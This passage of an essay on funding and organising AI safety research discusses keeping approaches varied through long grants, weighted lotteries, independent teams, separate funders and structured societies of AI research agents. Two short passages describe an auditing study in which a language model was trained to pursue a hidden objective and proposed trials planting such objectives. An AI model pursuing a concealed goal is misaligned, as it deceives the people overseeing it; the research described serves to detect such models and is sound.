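Keeping approaches varied also requires knowing which ones are neglected. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* classified the projects that mentors offered at MATS and three other programmes by theme. Programmes could publish their own counts before each application round, so that researchers who care most about solving the problem would know where one more person would add the most. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS acted on its own count by planning to reduce the dominance of interpretability in its portfolio.

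### Long grants for small groups

Reserving a place for one person may achieve nothing if the approach needs several people and years of preparation. Groups build up equipment, skills and ideas that suit one line of work, so they can't easily change direction when a funder wants more variety. Supporting a group that already works on an unpopular approach is often easier than persuading another group to start one.

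Some evidence comes from biology. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter federal grants. The Hughes scientists explored more new topics and produced more highly cited papers, but also more poorly cited ones. They were an elite group with generous support, so longer grants may not explain the whole difference.

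If each researcher cost $150,000 a year, a group of five would cost $3.75 million over five years, about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave AI safety in 2025. More seriously, a funder can't take the money back if the approach turns out badly. A review after two or three years could limit the loss, provided the reviewers ask whether the group has learned anything as well as whether the approach has worked.

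Researchers who pursue unpopular approaches are less likely to make discoveries and get credit for them, although everyone benefits from learning that an approach failed. It would be fairer to compensate them for this risk, for example with higher pay or a guaranteed year of salary after the grant ends. This would also make it easier to recruit people to take the risk, particularly junior researchers with few publications.

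### Weighted lotteries

Reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar proposals. In a partial lottery, they reject the clearly unsound ones, perhaps accept a few exceptional ones, and choose among the rest at random. A weighted lottery gives the approaches that reviewers prefer a better chance of funding, but always leaves the others some chance.

Suppose 50 sound proposals compete for ten grants, and five of them take an unpopular approach. A committee that always ranks these five just below the cutoff will fund none of them. A lottery that gives every proposal an equal chance will fund one of the five on average, and at least one about 69 percent of the time.

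A lottery that gives every candidate the same odds doesn't necessarily save a declining approach. In the hiring model's worked example, with a favouritism of 0.2 and a 10 percent share for the better paradigm, that paradigm's candidates had a pass rate 4.4 percentage points below their rivals'. If such a lottery decided half of all cases, the gap would shrink to 2.2 points. The better paradigm would decline more slowly, but it would still decline unless the lottery favoured its candidates.

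A lottery also discards what reviewers know. That matters little when they can't tell which of several sound proposals is better, and MATS, in its own analysis, describes fine distinctions among its best applicants as largely guesswork. But a lottery would be a wasteful way to choose between two methods that a team could test in a week. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation have used lotteries for some grants, so the practice is feasible, but there is little evidence on whether it leads to more discoveries.

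### Working apart before comparing

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which published the first image of a black hole in 2019, had four separate teams turn its data into an image. The teams used different methods and didn't see one another's results until all of them had an image. Because the images were similar, the collaboration could be more confident that no team had copied another's mistake.

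Alignment researchers have done something comparable. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using several techniques. The fourth had less access to the model and its training data.

This practice makes errors more independent, as in the example of five people checking an argument. It preserves variety in how people test a claim but not in which approaches they pursue. It also duplicates work, so it suits high-stakes claims, such as a claim that a model is safe to release.

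A short separation with an agreed end is very different from a general policy of limiting communication, which the Zollman effect might seem to support. In some models, such a policy caused delays and lasting divisions. It would also weaken the norm that scientists share their results, which everyone else's work depends on. Researchers would probably find ways around it, and nobody can be sure in advance which problems are hard enough to justify it. Encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias carries the same risk of division and can also damage public trust in a field.

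More sharing may be useful where companies keep results to themselves. In one version of the bandit model, a small group reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own. That group tends to find the right answer more often, because the others have less evidence and keep exploring for longer. But the others may never learn what it found. AI companies are in a similar position when they read public alignment research and withhold their own. Requiring them to publish safety results after a delay would let others benefit, though it might make the companies less willing to pay for the research.

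### Funders who decide separately

Suppose an unusual but sound proposal has a 20 percent chance of a grant from any one funder. If three funders decide independently, its chance of at least one grant is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. If all three follow the same evaluators, the chance stays at 20 percent. Independent decisions also help weak proposals, since one with a 10 percent chance at each funder would have a 27 percent chance overall.

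When funders decide separately, applicants write more applications and funders repeat one another's checks. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, lets several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants while each keeps control of its own money. This could help small funders take part, but they add less variety if they all defer to the same evaluators.

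Funders may also depend on the same source of wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, several funders might cut their grants at once, leaving a group working on an unpopular approach with nowhere else to apply. Public money such as the Alignment Project's offers partial protection, though AI companies contribute to that too, including £5.6 million of its £27 million from OpenAI.

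### Scarce mentors, drifting recruits and other costs

Weak approaches take up mentors' time as well as money. PIBBSS calls mentorship scarce in the field, and mentoring a fellow on a hopeless project leaves less time for others. In 2023 PIBBSS let a handful of fellows work without a mentor if they had exciting ideas and had shown they could work independently. Nora and Dusan thought this went well. Working without a mentor suits experienced researchers, who made up most of that cohort, but PIBBSS had found the year before that fellows with little research experience needed more structure.

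Recruits who doubt the problem, or who have good careers elsewhere, may drift to other work. Critics of PIBBSS expected people from distant fields to do this. The organisers saw no sign of it after the first year, though they said it was too early to tell, and after the second they were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows stayed. However, these fellows had chosen a programme about AI risk, so their staying is little evidence of what committed sceptics would do. Grants that pay people to work on alignment within their own disciplines reduce the risk, because a physicist who returns to physics has still finished the project.

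Some approaches are too dangerous to pursue for the sake of variety. If testing an approach requires training a much more capable model, the test could cause the harm the research is meant to prevent.

Lasting disagreement can also help people who want to delay action. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoke was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company that opposed a safety rule could similarly fund honest researchers whose methods happen to find little danger. Funders who protect minority approaches can reduce this problem by requiring researchers to state in advance which results would count against their approach.

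### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can change approach more easily than human researchers because they don't need years of retraining and have no careers to lose. A laboratory can put 30 percent of its agents on an unpopular idea for a week and then reassign them. But the agents may all have the same ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model generated 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 200 (5 percent) were distinct. Running more copies of the model would add few new ones.

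Asaria and colleagues propose organising AI agents somewhat like human scientists. A few hundred lead agents, called principal investigators, each have a lasting identity and a role. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend promising results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a computing budget but assigns no tasks. Principal investigators decide whether to apply, and three AI judges score each proposal separately, for its method, value and boldness. If the judges can see applicants' reputations, a lottery decides among proposals near the funding line, so that early winners don't keep winning on reputation alone. Agents present their results at occasional conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone learns which one is ahead.

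In the first trial, with about ten thousand agents, the mayor asked for ways to improve the initial training of language models. The agents soon converged on one idea, building a large model from a smaller trained one. A laboratory that had taken no part in the early work then rebuilt the experiment with stricter accounting and reported the same quality with about 30 percent less computing power. Other laboratories disagreed, and the mayor opened a new call to settle the question. The laboratories therefore checked the work independently without being told to, but their approaches did not vary much. The mayor had also written each later call in response to earlier papers, which narrowed the topic further.

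The judge of boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Either the judge was too harsh or bold proposals were rare, even though some agents had instructions to be mavericks. In Arman's experiment with much smaller models, permanent roles made groups worse at giving up a false claim. Roles may work better when they determine which projects get computing power than when they only affect a discussion, but Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with simpler ones that have the same budget. They also consider three judges a bare minimum, because a panel of similar AI systems resembles one drawn from a single school.

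Another difficulty is that proposals take little effort to produce. One small call attracted nearly a hundred, and AI judges have to read them all. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging agents for each application or limiting how many each laboratory can submit, though such limits could also discourage unusual ideas.

Anyone can measure how well a language model predicts text, which gave the trial an advantage that most alignment research lacks. A similar trial for alignment would need a question with a known answer. Experimenters could plant a hidden objective in a model, as Marks and colleagues did, and have several populations of agents, with 5, 20 or 50 percent mavericks, try to find it. They could then count how often each population succeeded and how many different methods it tried, and repeat the trial as often as their computing budget allowed.
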